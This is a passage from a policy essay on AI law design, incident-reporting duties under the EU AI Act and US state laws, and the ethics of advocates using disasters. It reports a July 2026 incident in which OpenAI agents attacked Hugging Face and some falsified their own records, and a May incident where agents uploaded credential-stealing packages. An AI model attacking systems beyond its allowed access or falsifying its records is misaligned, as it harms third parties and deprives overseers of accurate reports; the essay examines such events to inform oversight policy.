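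An expiry date means legislators must vote again to keep a law after the alarm has passed. If Labouchere's clause on "gross indecency" had lapsed after five years, Parliament would have had to renew it before a court could convict Oscar Wilde under it in 1895. But good laws lapse as easily as bad ones. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. Companies may also put off expensive safety work if they expect the law requiring it to expire.

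A scheduled review avoids that problem by keeping the law in force while officials examine it. California relies on recommendations to the legislature to keep SB 53's definitions up to date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But legislators can ignore a review, and they may have lost interest by the time it arrives.

New York instead lets its regulator make rules under the RAISE Act. Officials can then respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for another law. They can also weaken the rules without a vote, and a change of leadership can alter the agency's priorities.

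A limit on unrelated amendments would have blocked Labouchere's, but the Commons only adopted one three years later. In Congress, a strict limit would also prevent stalled bills from being attached to must-pass legislation, which is one of the few ways they can still become law. Safety advocates and supporters of pre-emption both want to keep that option for their own bills.

### Incident reports as evidence

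When an AI system fails during a private test, its developer may be the only one who knows. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). If companies had a legal duty to report, officials would depend less on what they choose to disclose. In July 2025 only China and the EU had such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

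The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains. Article 73 covers high-risk systems. Article 55(1)(c) covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must report to the European Commission's AI Office. But the Act defines "serious incident" only for systems. Legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT came out and never adapted the definition, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

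The table applies the EU and Californian definitions to the July incident, following LawAI's analysis. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| What developers must report | Did the July incident qualify? |
|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure |
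| EU: breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | There is no public sign of one |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not, because "property" seems to mean physical objects |
| EU guidelines: serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if this includes attacks by a model |
| California: theft of weights that causes death or injury | No |
| California: loss of control that causes death or injury | No |
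| California: a catastrophe with 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| California: a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, though the state said no |

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. The Commission's non-binding guidelines classify serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and OpenAI had signed a voluntary code of practice with a similar rule. It was also uncertain whether the Act applied, because it mainly covers models on the EU market and the model most responsible for the attack was internal. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident, which probably brought the case within the Act.

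LawAI attributes the report partly to luck. In May 2026 OpenAI agents had uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. If the next accident involves only unreleased models, a developer could argue that the duty to report does not apply.

The state laws have firmer deadlines. Illinois will use New York's deadlines, which are much shorter than California's, and will also take reports from the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A short deadline helps little if the law's definition of a reportable incident excludes what happened. The July attack involved about 700 agents, some of which falsified their own records, but California did not require a report.

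LawAI wants California to replace these thresholds with events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or launching a cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. Developers would also have to report near misses and cover all their general-purpose models, not just those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state could compel records and testimony. These changes would cover the July incident, but they would produce many more reports, and the state would need skilled staff to pick out the important ones. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

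LawAI suggests that the EU, like aviation regulators, protect companies from penalties if they report incidents. This would encourage candour, though it could let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting promptly.

Reports to a regulator do not automatically become public. California exempts them from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and publishes only an annual summary. There are good reasons to keep some details from hackers, but an anonymous summary is unlikely to persuade many legislators, since even the Lords committee's full evidence failed to interest most MPs.

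Even good incident records need careful reading. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 publicly known incidents and found that outsiders such as journalists and users had detected 95 per cent of them. The figure probably exaggerates how rarely companies find their own failures, because a problem a company finds and fixes quietly never enters the database. Mumtaz et al. also found no public sign of a report in 83 per cent of the cases where the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems would be relevant. But they used automated keyword searches, and their sample begins in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

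A rising number of incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could separate these for self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California must report their collisions and the state records the miles they drive. Anyone can therefore check the number of collisions per mile. Developers of AI agents would have to disclose how much their agents are used before legislators could tell whether the risk per task was rising.

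### The ethics of using a crisis

Elmore says she will never hope for a disaster, and considers it callous to hope for one for the sake of a law. But she thinks advocates have a duty to make sure people learn from a disaster if it happens. A commenter suggested that advocates could instead hope for "windows of opportunity", which need not involve anyone getting hurt. The release of ChatGPT opened one such window.

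Using a disaster that has already happened is easier to justify. If safety advocates stay silent out of respect, lobbyists and politicians will still offer their explanations and remedies. The people affected may also want their story told. Megan Garcia chose to testify for SB 243 after her son's death, and Elliston Berry's mother went to politicians herself. Eliza Armstrong, by contrast, was 13 and had no say in what Stead did to get his story.

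Dramatising an incident also affects which remedy seems to fit. Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that the real lesson was not that AI had "gone rogue", and that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. People are likely to want a kill switch if they picture a machine with a will of its own, and more likely to want rules for test environments if they picture a company that failed to contain a dangerous test. Such rules would have done more to prevent the July attack.

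The argument for dramatising evidence is that sober evidence often gets no response. Stead's methods worked, and his conviction came too late to harm the bill. An advocate who exaggerates today has less protection, because other experts can discredit a claim about an AI model within days, while Congress is likely to need months to pass a bill that depends on it.
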